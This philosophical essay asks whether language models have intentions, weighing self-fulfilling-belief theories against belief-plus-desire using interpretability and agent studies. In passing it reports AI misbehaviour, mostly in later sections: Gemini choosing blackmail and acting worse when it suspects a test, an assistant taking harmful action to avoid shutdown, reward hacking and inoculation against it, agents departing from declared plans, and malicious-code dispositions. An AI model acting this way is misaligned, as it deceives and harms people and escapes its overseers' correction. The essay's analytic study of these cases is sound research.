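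It is less clear that the model had an intention. "Honest" names a standard, and having it in mind isn't the same as believing that one will say a particular thing. A person might tell the truth because she thinks of honesty and cares about it, as belief-plus-desire psychology would lead us to expect. The basic version of the lens detects only single-token concepts, so it couldn't reveal a thought as specific as "I'll tell her that the plan won't work". In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick", which the researchers describe as signatures of the model's intentions. These words suggest how the model is acting, but not which malicious code it is about to write.

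### Five marks of an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks what a state inside a language model would have to be like to count as an intention. His preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?" compares such states with human intentions on five properties, which he explains in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*:

1. Directive function. An intention's job is to make the world fit it, whereas a belief's job is to fit the world.
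2. Distance in time. A person can intend to snap her fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
3. Abstraction. A dancer may intend an exact series of movements, but someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves open which job and how.
4. Commitment. An intention settles on one of several options, so a person's intentions are usually consistent with each other. She also doesn't reopen the question without a reason.
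5. Planning. People reason from their intentions to the means of carrying them out, and dismiss options that conflict with them.

Williams doesn't offer these five properties as a definition of intention. A state could have some and lack others, and he thinks it may be more informative to say which ones it has than to insist on a yes or no. The properties also depend on one another. For example, people need to plan partly because their intentions are abstract, and they can't get far with planning unless they commit to something. He takes much of his account of commitment and planning from Bratman, so a state with all five properties would fit Bratman's planning theory very well.

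Strong cognitivists will object to the way he uses directive function to separate intentions from beliefs. They hold that intentions are beliefs, so a state with a directive function can still be a belief. Friedman and Duede describe a common method with the same problem. Researchers list the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, then classify a state inside a model by which list it matches. The state must match "exactly one" list. On the strong cognitivist's view, an intention would match the lists for both beliefs and intentions, so the method could never identify an intention.

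The cognitivist can still ask whether a state directs what the model does, but she must ask separately whether it is a belief about what the model will do. Researchers can show that a state helps cause an act by altering the state and seeing whether the act changes. Predicting the act from the activations shows only that they contain information about it, as dark clouds contain information about rain. Neither result shows that the state is a belief. To count as one, the state should also contain information that the model can use in other ways, such as to say what it is about to do.

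### States that set a task

Williams first examines states called function vectors. If a prompt lists the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small" and then gives the word "up", a capable model will write "down" without being told to give opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues found that a particular vector in the activations is largely responsible for this. When they added the vector while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples, the model wrote "rare". They found other vectors for translating English into Spanish and for naming the capitals of countries.

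Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, patterns in the activations that seem to stand for particular concepts. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, they suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language. These features are abstract in Williams's sense, since they determine the task but not the word or the language. However, the researchers had to make the synonym features about four times as strong as usual, so the intervention may exaggerate their normal role.

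Function vectors clearly help cause what a model writes, but there is little reason to call them beliefs about what it will write. The vector for opposites makes the model write "rare" after "common", just as pressing caps lock makes a computer produce capitals, and we wouldn't say the computer believes it is about to produce them.

Williams adds that even the directive function is complicated, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. A function vector that is active during that stage may only describe what the user's examples have in common, and start to direct the model's behaviour later.

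Some philosophers also think that the function of a state depends on its history. On this view, a heart's function is to pump blood because that is why hearts evolved. A function vector may have developed during a network's original training because it improved predictions of existing texts, and it may influence the model's own writing only as a side effect. Williams suggests that some models have states with a directive function in this historical sense and others don't, depending on whether their training included generating text.

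A cognitivist might welcome this history. The state first predicts what comes next in other people's texts. When the network starts to write, the words it predicts are the words that appear, so the same state helps to produce what it predicts. Velleman told a similar story about the human will. But a state with this history could be self-fulfilling without being an intention, as the insomniac's belief is.

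### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The other states that Williams examines come from an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it didn't improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

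These features affected the whole line. The "rabbit" features made the word "like" more likely, presumably because a comparison is an easy way to mention a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a line about boxes of books, for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." In the carrot poem, changing the features worked only at the line break, so the network seems to choose its candidate words once and then refer back to them as it writes.

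The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. But the main result doesn't depend on their elaborate method. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) changed the rhymes of many models by adding a vector to the activations at the end of the preceding line. This also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and the method worked in models with as few as a billion weights. Maar and colleagues describe such planning as simple and heuristic, and point out that a writer can find a rhyme without much ability to plan.

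Williams thinks the planned words do fairly well on distance, abstraction and planning, and worst on commitment. In the couplet, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active at the same time, and each makes its own ending more likely. The software then picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so running the same prompt ten times might produce "rabbit" seven times and something else the other three. Petra may want to visit both Paris and New York, but she doesn't intend to be in both on the same night and leave the outcome to chance.

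This is how a prediction would look. A forecaster can coherently give "rabbit" a probability of 70 per cent and "habit" 20 per cent, so the competing features look more like degrees of confidence than intentions. Setiya could perhaps count them as weak intentions, but they would then raise the same problem for cognitivism as Petra's incompatible intentions to be in two cities, each held with 45 per cent confidence.

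The words the model has already written also help settle how the line ends. After "His hunger was like a starving", the word "habit" hardly makes sense, even if the feature for it was highly active at the line break. Petra's decision, by contrast, rules out New York before she has done anything.

The features for planned words therefore help to cause the ending of the line and also carry information about it, which makes them better candidates for self-fulfilling beliefs than function vectors are. But the "green" feature is also active when the model reads the word "green" in other texts, so it can't by itself amount to a belief that the model is going to write "green". A cognitivist would have to say that it becomes such a belief by being active at the line break and guiding the next line. Her case would be stronger if the model could report at that moment which word it had planned, but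 the couplet experiment doesn't test this.

Models may be unable to report some of what their activations contain about their replies. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* reports that probes can predict many features of a reply from the model's activations as it processes the prompt, including how long the reply will be and which characters a story will have. Yet when Binder and colleagues asked models to name the main character of a story they would write, the models did badly. The tasks differed, so this is a loose comparison. A probe may also succeed without detecting any plan. For example, hard mathematics questions get long answers, so a probe could predict an answer's length by detecting that the question is hard. Probes alone also can't show that what they detect causes the reply.

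The PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams* describes Williams's overall result as "mixed". It also lists a paper in which he and several colleagues argue that three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may all arise in some AI models. So he doesn't think the lack of commitment rules out every kind of intention.

### Telling whether one meant it

If someone jogs Petra's elbow and she spills her coffee, she knows without investigating that she didn't mean to spill it. Jack Lindsey tested something similar in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

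In other runs, Lindsey added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations before the inserted word. This made models more likely to say they had meant the word. Claude Opus 4.1 made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern only after the inserted word had no similar effect, so the models weren't just responding to the idea of bread. They seem to have compared the word with their activations from before it appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

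Lindsey describes the earlier state both as the model's prediction of its output and as its "intention", which is very close to what a strong cognitivist says about people. The state is something like a belief about the coming word, and it usually also causes the word. In this experiment it didn't, because Lindsey had put the word in the output himself, but the model still judged that it had meant the word. It is as if Petra were about to raise her hand at an auction, her neighbour lifted it for her, and she thought she had raised it herself.

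The result doesn't distinguish intending from expecting. If a friend finishes a sentence with the word you expected, you can tell by remembering what you expected, and a model could do the same with text written by someone else. Researchers could test this by inserting surprising words in the *user's* messages, adding matching patterns beforehand, and asking the model whether it had expected those words. If it judged these cases the same way as its own replies, its claim that it meant to say a word might mean little more than that it had expected the word.

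A model can also represent a word that it isn't about to write. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and they represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its usual level by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence. If the "rabbit" features had faded the same way, we would have no reason to compare them to an intention.

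### Finding a way across a grid

A route to a destination, unlike a rhyme, takes a series of separate acts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as an agent, meaning a model that takes actions to reach a goal. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time.

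The agent was good at choosing the means to reach its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and reached the goal in every run. But in grids with a key and no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An intention to reach the goal should have ruled out these detours. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

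To see whether the agent had a route in mind, they trained a decoder to predict its next ten moves from its activations. They counted a prediction of the first *N* moves as correct only if all *N* were right, so random guessing among the four directions would succeed with a probability of 0.25ᴺ. Their best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations just before the agent reasoned, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations just after. For the first five moves, the best result was only 7.3 per cent, using activations from before the reasoning, although guessing would achieve about 0.1 per cent.

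Reasoning therefore made the next move easier to predict but the longer route harder to predict. The agent may not need to keep the route in its activations after it has written out its reasoning. But if it doesn't keep the route anywhere, it is less like Petra, who still has a plan for the rest of her journey as she leaves for the airport.

Arghal and colleagues also reconstructed the agent's own map of the grid from its activations. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were the best available according to this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were also the best available according to the map. This suggests that the agent often went wrong because it had misread the grid, not because it wasn't trying to reach the goal. The researchers call these maps beliefs, but they represent where things are, not what the agent is going to do. A belief-plus-desire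 account would combine the map with a desire to reach the goal.

The states that predict the agent's next moves are closer to beliefs about its upcoming acts, but Arghal and colleagues couldn't show that these states cause the moves. They altered the network's activations as if the agent or the goal were on a different square. Altering a single layer, at positions like those the probes had used, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either where the agent read the grid or just before it moved. This shows that the moves depend on what the network has computed about the grid, but not that they depend on anything like a plan.

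### Keeping to a stated plan

An agent that writes out a plan before it starts can refer to the plan as it acts, unlike the models that forecast their own behaviour in a separate conversation. In ReAct, a common design for agents, the model writes some reasoning as it works, partly to keep track of its plans. A plan such as "I'll check that the file exists and then delete it" also has the same form as Petra's "I will go", which cognitivists take to express a belief.

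However, agents don't necessarily follow the plans they state. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare? (2026)* calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". In the study, an agent chooses a way of planning for a task, and a verifier checks whether its actions preserve the structure of the plan it declared. The worry is that agents instead react to events one step at a time. Most evaluations would miss this because they focus on whether the agent completes the task, which it can do without following its plan.

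An agent may also fail because its plan was bad. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics (2026)* counts a plan as valid only if the agent can carry out each action when it comes to it and has reached the goal by the end. In one version of the test, the agents had some tools for inspecting their surroundings and others for changing them. An attempt ended as soon as the agent tried something the situation didn't allow, and most failed attempts ended this way. The agents changed their surroundings far more often than they inspected them. Agents with a critic, or with a memory for reflecting on earlier attempts, did no better than ReAct.

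The agents also rarely recognised that a goal was unachievable, though they almost never gave up on one that was achievable. If they intended to reach the unachievable goals, cognitivism implies they believed they would, and this belief hardly responded to evidence that they couldn't. They may instead have had no view about whether they would succeed and just taken whatever step seemed plausible next. The planning theory allows a similar pair of interpretations, since a plan is supposed to fit what the planner believes is possible.

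These failures don't show that the agents abandoned their plans. An agent whose plan left out the key would also end up trying to open a locked door if it followed that plan exactly. Even dropping a plan shows a lack of commitment only if the agent has no good reason to drop it, since sensible people change their plans when they learn something new.

Even an agent that keeps to its plan may be treating it as an instruction. The shopper in Anscombe's example could be using a list his wife wrote, which would guide him as well as his own. Similarly, a plan in the prompt can describe what an agent will do, and cause the agent to do it, without expressing any belief of the agent's. To test for this, researchers could replace an agent's plan with an equally good one and see whether the agent notices. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words suggests that some models might. If an agent followed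 the substitute just as readily and later said it had meant to all along, its stated plans would be poor evidence of what it had intended.

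## Does self-fulfilling belief explain models better than belief plus desire?

An agent that followed any plan placed in its prompt might do so because it wants to finish the task and believes that following the plan will do that. Alternatively, a statement that it will take a certain step might be enough to make it take that step. The first explanation combines a belief with a desire, while the second uses only a self-fulfilling belief. Orla's Celsius replies could also be explained either way.

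Both explanations fit the replies, so to choose between them we need to know whether models have anything like desires, and what they do when a desire and a self-description favour different actions.

### Do models want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. On this definition, a system without desires has no beliefs either, so nobody could explain a model's behavior by its beliefs alone.

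The best behavioural evidence for desires probably comes from coding agents. They break a large task into parts, write a plan, test the code and try again when something fails, as we would expect if they wanted working code. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user sets the goal, that each session typically starts without memory of earlier ones, and that an agent's behaviour may come from a mix of competing influences.

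They consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, which is hard to reconcile with the model pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. The second reply would suit a defender of belief-plus-desire psychology, but it needs independent support, because almost anything a model writes could count as an attempt to please someone.

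Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for more systematic evidence. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

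P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

Φ converts the difference in value into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If the model's preferences were cyclical, no assignment of values could fit them well.

The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, compared with the quarter expected from random preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60 per cent of the time.

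They also described situations that could lead to better or worse outcomes, and tested whether the value a model gave each situation reflected its likely outcomes. This was increasingly true of larger models, but not when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This finding is more relevant to belief-plus-desire psychology than consistency is, because it suggests that models value some things for their likely results.

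But most of this evidence comes from asking models what they would prefer. A model could give equally orderly answers by predicting what a certain kind of assistant would say. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. That would make sense if the models had learned a similar picture of what an AI prefers.

One finding by Mazeika and colleagues is harder to explain by a self-description. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked outright. If the denial expresses its view of itself, its choices don't follow that view. A defender of self-fulfilling belief would have to say that the model's real self-description differs from the one it gives, and would then need a way to find out what the real one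 is.

### Goals without a self-description

Reinforcement learning further supports the belief-plus-desire account, because it rewards behaviour regardless of what the system would say about itself, and it works even on systems that say nothing. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. An agent trained on levels with coins in various places went for the coin instead. Changing the training levels changed the goal the agent acquired, though neither agent had a description of itself to fulfil.

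Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use these agents to illustrate a definition of intent that doesn't mention beliefs about one's own conduct. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

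In simplified notation, an agent that follows the policy π intends the outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. *U* is how good things are for the agent, and E is the average it expects. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, so that it doesn't get credit for lucky results.

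The definition gives the right answers about Petra. If she were guaranteed to be in Paris whether or not she flew, not flying would be at least as good for her, so she intends to get to Paris. If her share of the pollution were guaranteed whether or not she flew, not flying would be no better for her than it is now, so she doesn't intend to pollute. Marušić and Schwenkler reach the same conclusion from her reasons for believing that she will buy a ticket. Ward and colleagues use only what she values and what she thinks her actions will cause, which makes their definition close to a mathematical version of belief-plus-desire psychology.

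Ward and colleagues' definition isn't a complete rival to cognitivism. They say it covers the intention with which an agent acts, not an intention for the future. It can explain why the man at the pump is pumping, but not what his intention to leave town consists of before he acts on it. But the definition suggests that researchers can find out what a model was trying to achieve without knowing what it expects of itself.

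To apply the definition, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. When researchers put a coin right in front of the first CoinRun agent, it kept running to the end, so it hadn't been running to get the coin. Ward and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance called.

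The test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make the explosive, because it refused when he already knew how. It seems much more likely that the extra remark made the request look suspicious.

A self-description could also explain the heart-attack case. If GPT-4 expects to respond as a sensible adviser would, it will respond differently once an ambulance is coming. The test does distinguish such a general description from one that specifies the behavior itself. A model that gives temperatures in Celsius only because it expects to should keep doing so when the choice of unit no longer matters.

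Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, found conduct that persisted when the goal no longer required it. In one of their scenarios, a user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to her boss. The model can suggest that she discuss her ambitions or that she spread rumours about the boss. Another version doesn't limit her to the boss's job, so the rumours are no longer needed. In tests like this, Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for unethical intent of the models tested, but only because it usually chose the unethical option in both versions. Its bad advice looks more like a trait than a means of getting the user a job. That doesn't show that the model expected to give bad advice, since a habit would also persist.

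### When only the description changes

The best evidence for self-fulfilling belief is that a model's behavior can change when researchers change only what it has read about itself. Two copies of LLaMA received the same rewards for reviewing films in German, but only the copy trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that answers in German, learned to earn them. Both copies had the same incentive to use German, so a theory based only on rewards would predict that they behave alike.

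*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* goes further and tries to explain all of a model's behavior by prediction, without any utility or reward function. It defines actions as a subset of the beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them. "I grab that glass of water" qualifies because I grab the glass whenever I believe I will. A goal is then an outcome that the predictor thinks is probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated".

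This comes close to extending strong cognitivism to everything an agent does, but the definition of a goal is too broad. Petra thinks she will probably contribute to global warming, and this depends on her boarding the plane, so the definition counts it as one of her goals. The theory seems to need a way to distinguish what she aims at from what she merely expects, and desire is the obvious candidate.

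The essay also acknowledges a difficulty with long-term goals. A future Olympic champion may start out thinking that she probably won't win a medal. The essay proposes that she is strongly biased towards believing she will win one, and that her other beliefs, such as those about her diet and training, adjust to fit that belief. But a state that persists despite the evidence and makes the rest of her life conform to it has the direction of fit of a desire. Calling it a biased belief may be accurate in some systems, but that doesn't show that they work without desires.

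The essay's main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognises that a scenario is an artificial test and sometimes behaves badly anyway. In one case, it wrote that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay takes this to show that Gemini works out which story is most coherent and then continues it, whereas an agent with stable preferences would want the same things in every setting.

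That is a plausible reading, but in the same research Gemini was more likely to misbehave when it thought the test was a puzzle or simulation than when it thought it was a trap. A constant desire to do what the experimenters expected, combined with varying beliefs about what they expected, would also produce this pattern.

According to the essay, the paper "The Artificial Self" directly compared the effects of an AI assistant's described identity and its goal. The assistant had to choose between taking a harmful action and accepting a shutdown that would end its work towards the goal. Changing the identity described in the prompt affected its choice about as much as changing the goal did. This suggests that descriptions matter a good deal, but the essay notes that changing an AI's identity also changes its goals, so the result doesn't show that the description had an effect independent of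 them.

### Does enactment need a standing motive?

Belief-plus-desire psychology has a simple explanation for all such experiments, which is that a description can't change a model's behavior unless the model is already disposed to act on it. Training gives a model a standing motive to continue text accurately, or to stay in character, and the description only specifies what accuracy or the character requires. Similarly, an actor who wants to play Hamlet well will speak differently if someone hands him a revised script. His desire hasn't changed, but the script affects what he says only because he has that desire.

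The claim that a model has a motive to continue text accurately is hard to refute, because such a motive can explain conformity to any description. That isn't a fault in itself. Thirst can explain drinking from any glass, while a belief about where the water is explains the choice of glass. But thirst also explains why someone looks for water when there is none in sight and stops once she has drunk enough. If the model's motive explains only that it continues the text, it adds nothing to the description of what the model does.

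This disposition may not be a desire in Stalnaker's sense. Someone who wanted her predictions to be accurate might steer events to make them easier to predict. In its original training, a network predicts texts that people have already written and that it cannot change, so training never rewards it for changing the world to match its predictions. It learns to give probable continuations much as a calculator gives correct sums, and we don't say that a calculator wants to be right.

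A motive to stay in character is more plausible for a chatbot, because its developers reward replies that suit the assistant. We could look for this motive as we look for other desires. A model that wanted to remain honest might ask its developers not to train it on examples of lying, while one that merely wrote honest replies need not. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to more drastic future changes to their own preferences. But the models were again answering questions about outcomes, and had no chance to prevent the changes.

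The two accounts also partly overlap, because Velleman's theories include desires or something like them, though Setiya's doesn't. The table compares what we would look for in a model under each account.

| Account | What produces the act | What a model should do if the account applies to it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief plus desire | A desire for some result and a belief about how to get it | Stop when the act no longer serves the result |
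| Velleman's early theory | An expectation, a desire that it come true, and a desire for self-knowledge | Enact mainly those descriptions that it also has some desire to fulfil |
| Velleman's later theory | An expectation and a sub-personal aim of self-understanding | Enact descriptions of itself more readily than descriptions of others |
| Setiya's theory | A belief with the power to motivate | Act on the belief without any separate desire or aim |

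The first cognitivist theory in the table is hard to distinguish from belief-plus-desire psychology by experiment, because it already includes two desires. Finding a standing motive to stay in character would support both equally.

Velleman's later theory fits models best. Training gives the network a general tendency to enact many descriptions, and the theory doesn't require the network to want anything. People fail to fulfil unwelcome expectations, which counts against their having such a tendency, but a model might well enact a description whether or not it was welcome. But the network enacts descriptions of whichever character the prompt names, as it did with Pangolin. A tendency to make the text fit what is known about a character isn't an aim of understanding oneself, so models would support Velleman's account of how an expectation can produce conduct, but not the claim that the expectation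 is an intention.

Setiya's version is the real alternative to belief plus desire, and the hardest to confirm. If a description reliably leads to the conduct it describes, he can say that the belief itself has the power to motivate, while his opponent can say that the network has a tendency to conform to descriptions. These may be two descriptions of the same fact, unless the tendency has some other observable effect, such as making the model look for new ways to conform.

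### Changing the description and the reward separately

Researchers could still test whether descriptions or rewards determine a model's behaviour by varying each while holding the other fixed. They would train two copies of a model on articles reporting that Orla uses Celsius, and two more on articles reporting that it uses Fahrenheit. The articles would give no reason for Orla's choice, because a reason could instil a desire. They would then use reinforcement learning to reward one copy from each pair for replying in Celsius and the other for replying in Fahrenheit.

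All four copies would presumably learn to give whichever unit earned the reward during training, so the researchers should look at new situations, such as setting an oven or writing a ship's log. The table gives the predictions, assuming each copy still describes Orla as the articles did.

| | Rewarded for Celsius | Rewarded for Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Read that Orla uses Celsius | Celsius on either account | Celsius if the self-description governs, Fahrenheit if a rewarded desire does |
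| Read that Orla uses Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit if the self-description governs, Celsius if a rewarded desire does | Fahrenheit on either account |

The assumption might fail, because a copy that read about Celsius and was rewarded for Fahrenheit might come to describe itself as a Fahrenheit user. A cognitivist could then say that the reward changed what the copy did by changing what it expected itself to do. To check, the researchers would have to restore the original self-description without rewarding either unit, and see whether the copy went back to using Celsius.

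Asking whether the description or the reward had the larger effect wouldn't be enough. Nobody knows how many articles are equivalent to how many rewarded replies, so a researcher could make either look stronger by using more of it. The comparison in "The Artificial Self" has the same weakness. It would be more informative if a model's conduct didn't match its self-description, so that it still described itself as a Celsius user but gave Fahrenheit whenever it had the choice.

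Even that result could reflect habit rather than desire, so the researchers should add the test that Ward and colleagues propose. Suppose they had rewarded a copy whenever its readers understood the temperature, and it had settled on Fahrenheit as a result. They could then tell it that a display will convert every figure into each reader's preferred unit. If it had used Fahrenheit to make itself understood, it should no longer favor either unit. If it kept converting figures to Fahrenheit even when this took extra work, such as another calculation, a habit or a self-description would better explain its behavior.

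The Pangolin experiment comes close to half of this design, since it held the reward fixed and removed the description. The model needed the description to discover the reward, but not to keep speaking German afterwards. This suggests that the two accounts might apply at different stages, with a description starting the behavior and rewards then maintaining it.

The cheese experiment varied the documents and kept the examples of behavior the same, but the documents attributed the preference to a value, such as affordability. A defender of belief-plus-desire psychology can say that the model learned what to want from the documents.

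### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

Experiments on inoculation prompting come closest to changing how a model views its conduct without changing the conduct itself. Researchers take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour and add a sentence describing or requesting that behaviour to the prompts. They then test the trained model without the sentence.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers alone learned both habits. When the training prompts began "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish in later tests, though it still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without the added sentence later replied in Spanish about 60 per cent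 of the time. When the sentence accompanied only the Spanish answers in training, the model later replied reliably in French.

The model seems to have learned to speak Spanish when the prompt says it does, so training didn't need to change how it speaks without that prompt. Similarly, someone who wears a uniform because her employer requires it needn't conclude that she likes uniforms. The model's reliance on the prompt would explain why a sentence stating that it speaks Spanish made it speak less Spanish, which at first looks like the opposite of self-fulfilment.

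Tan and colleagues found similar effects on more worrying behaviour. Training on insecure code tends to make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, but the effect was much weaker when the training prompts began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A sentence stating that the model's code often contains a subtle error also reduced the misbehaviour. A similar sentence saying that the model writes code, without mentioning errors, did not. So the effect depends on what the sentence describes.

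In a November 2025 study, Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking and found that telling a model during training that the cheating was permitted changed how it generalised from learning to cheat. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting (2026)* reports that this was production reinforcement learning, the kind companies use on models they release, and that Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The result matches what Jose and Stastny found on a smaller scale when they gave Llama permission to cheat.

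A defender of self-fulfilling belief would say that a model that cheats without permission learns that it is an assistant that breaks rules, expects to break others, and therefore does. Permission would prevent this, because cheating with permission doesn't imply anything bad about the model. Similarly, Tan and colleagues propose that the added sentence "explains away" the malicious intent that a model would otherwise detect in its training examples.

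Belief plus desire explains the result just as easily. If cheating is forbidden, a model that wants to do what its users want has to act against that desire to earn the reward, so training weakens the desire. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can both earn the reward and satisfy the desire. The permission changes only its belief about what users want, so its desires don't change and it still behaves well elsewhere.

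A simpler explanation appeals to neither. Fine-tuning changes a network in order to reduce a measure of error, which for an answer *y* to a question *x* with an added sentence *s* is

loss = −log P(*y* | *s*, *x*)

Suppose a model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.001. The loss is about 6.9, and training will change the network to reduce it. If the added sentence raises the probability to 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01, which leaves little for training to change. Tan and colleagues think inoculation works this way, by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. In a separate study with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the prompts that most strongly elicited a behaviour before fine-tuning also gave the best protection against learning it, as this explanation predicts.

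The three explanations are partly compatible, since a self-description or a desire might be what makes an answer less surprising. But some later findings count against the model's understanding of itself being the main explanation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* mentions one study in which sentences that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour back even when they meant the opposite, and another that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. These findings are in some tension with Tan and colleagues' result, in which similar text failed to protect the model, but both could be true if the sentence's meaning accounts for only part of the effect.

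The same paper also reports that the protection is only partial against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and *Don't Inoculate Everything (2026)* notes that the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts. If permission had left the model with a settled view of itself as well behaved, and that view governed its conduct, an unrelated prompt shouldn't bring out the bad behaviour. A settled desire to behave well should also have prevented it. The behaviour's appearance under unrelated prompts is easiest to explain if training ties it loosely to certain kinds of prompt.

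Inoculation therefore doesn't clearly favor self-fulfilling belief over belief plus desire. It shows that how a prompt presents a behavior can affect what a model learns from it, but the researchers didn't vary the model's expectations about itself separately from its beliefs about what it was allowed to do.

### Does either vocabulary fit?

Perhaps models have neither intentions nor desires in the sense these theories assume. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. Millière and Buckner describe similar views. Eliminativists think attributing beliefs and desires to a model is a mistake, while fictionalists accept it as a useful pretence. David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that share some but not all features of human beliefs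 and desires.

Chalmers's proposal fits the evidence fairly well. A description learned in training may represent what Orla does, influence what the network writes and remain unaffected by whether the conduct is worthwhile. It would then have some features of a belief and some of an intention, and arguing over which it is might teach us little more. Researchers could still test whether it responds to evidence or to reasons, and what happens when they change it.

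By contrast, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that if we can truly say that a model answered a question, we should also accept that it has the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. If they are right, models have intentions, but we still wouldn't know whether those intentions consist of beliefs. People answer questions too, and philosophers still disagree about what people's intentions are.

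Patrick Butlin sets a higher standard for desire. According to Millière and Buckner, he thinks an agent has desires only if it uses its goals in practical reasoning and acquires a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals. This weakens the belief-plus-desire account of models, but it doesn't obviously help the cognitivist. Developers also choose many of the descriptions they train models on, and if a goal isn't a model's own because someone else supplied it, a belief about what the model will do seems not to be its own for the same reason.
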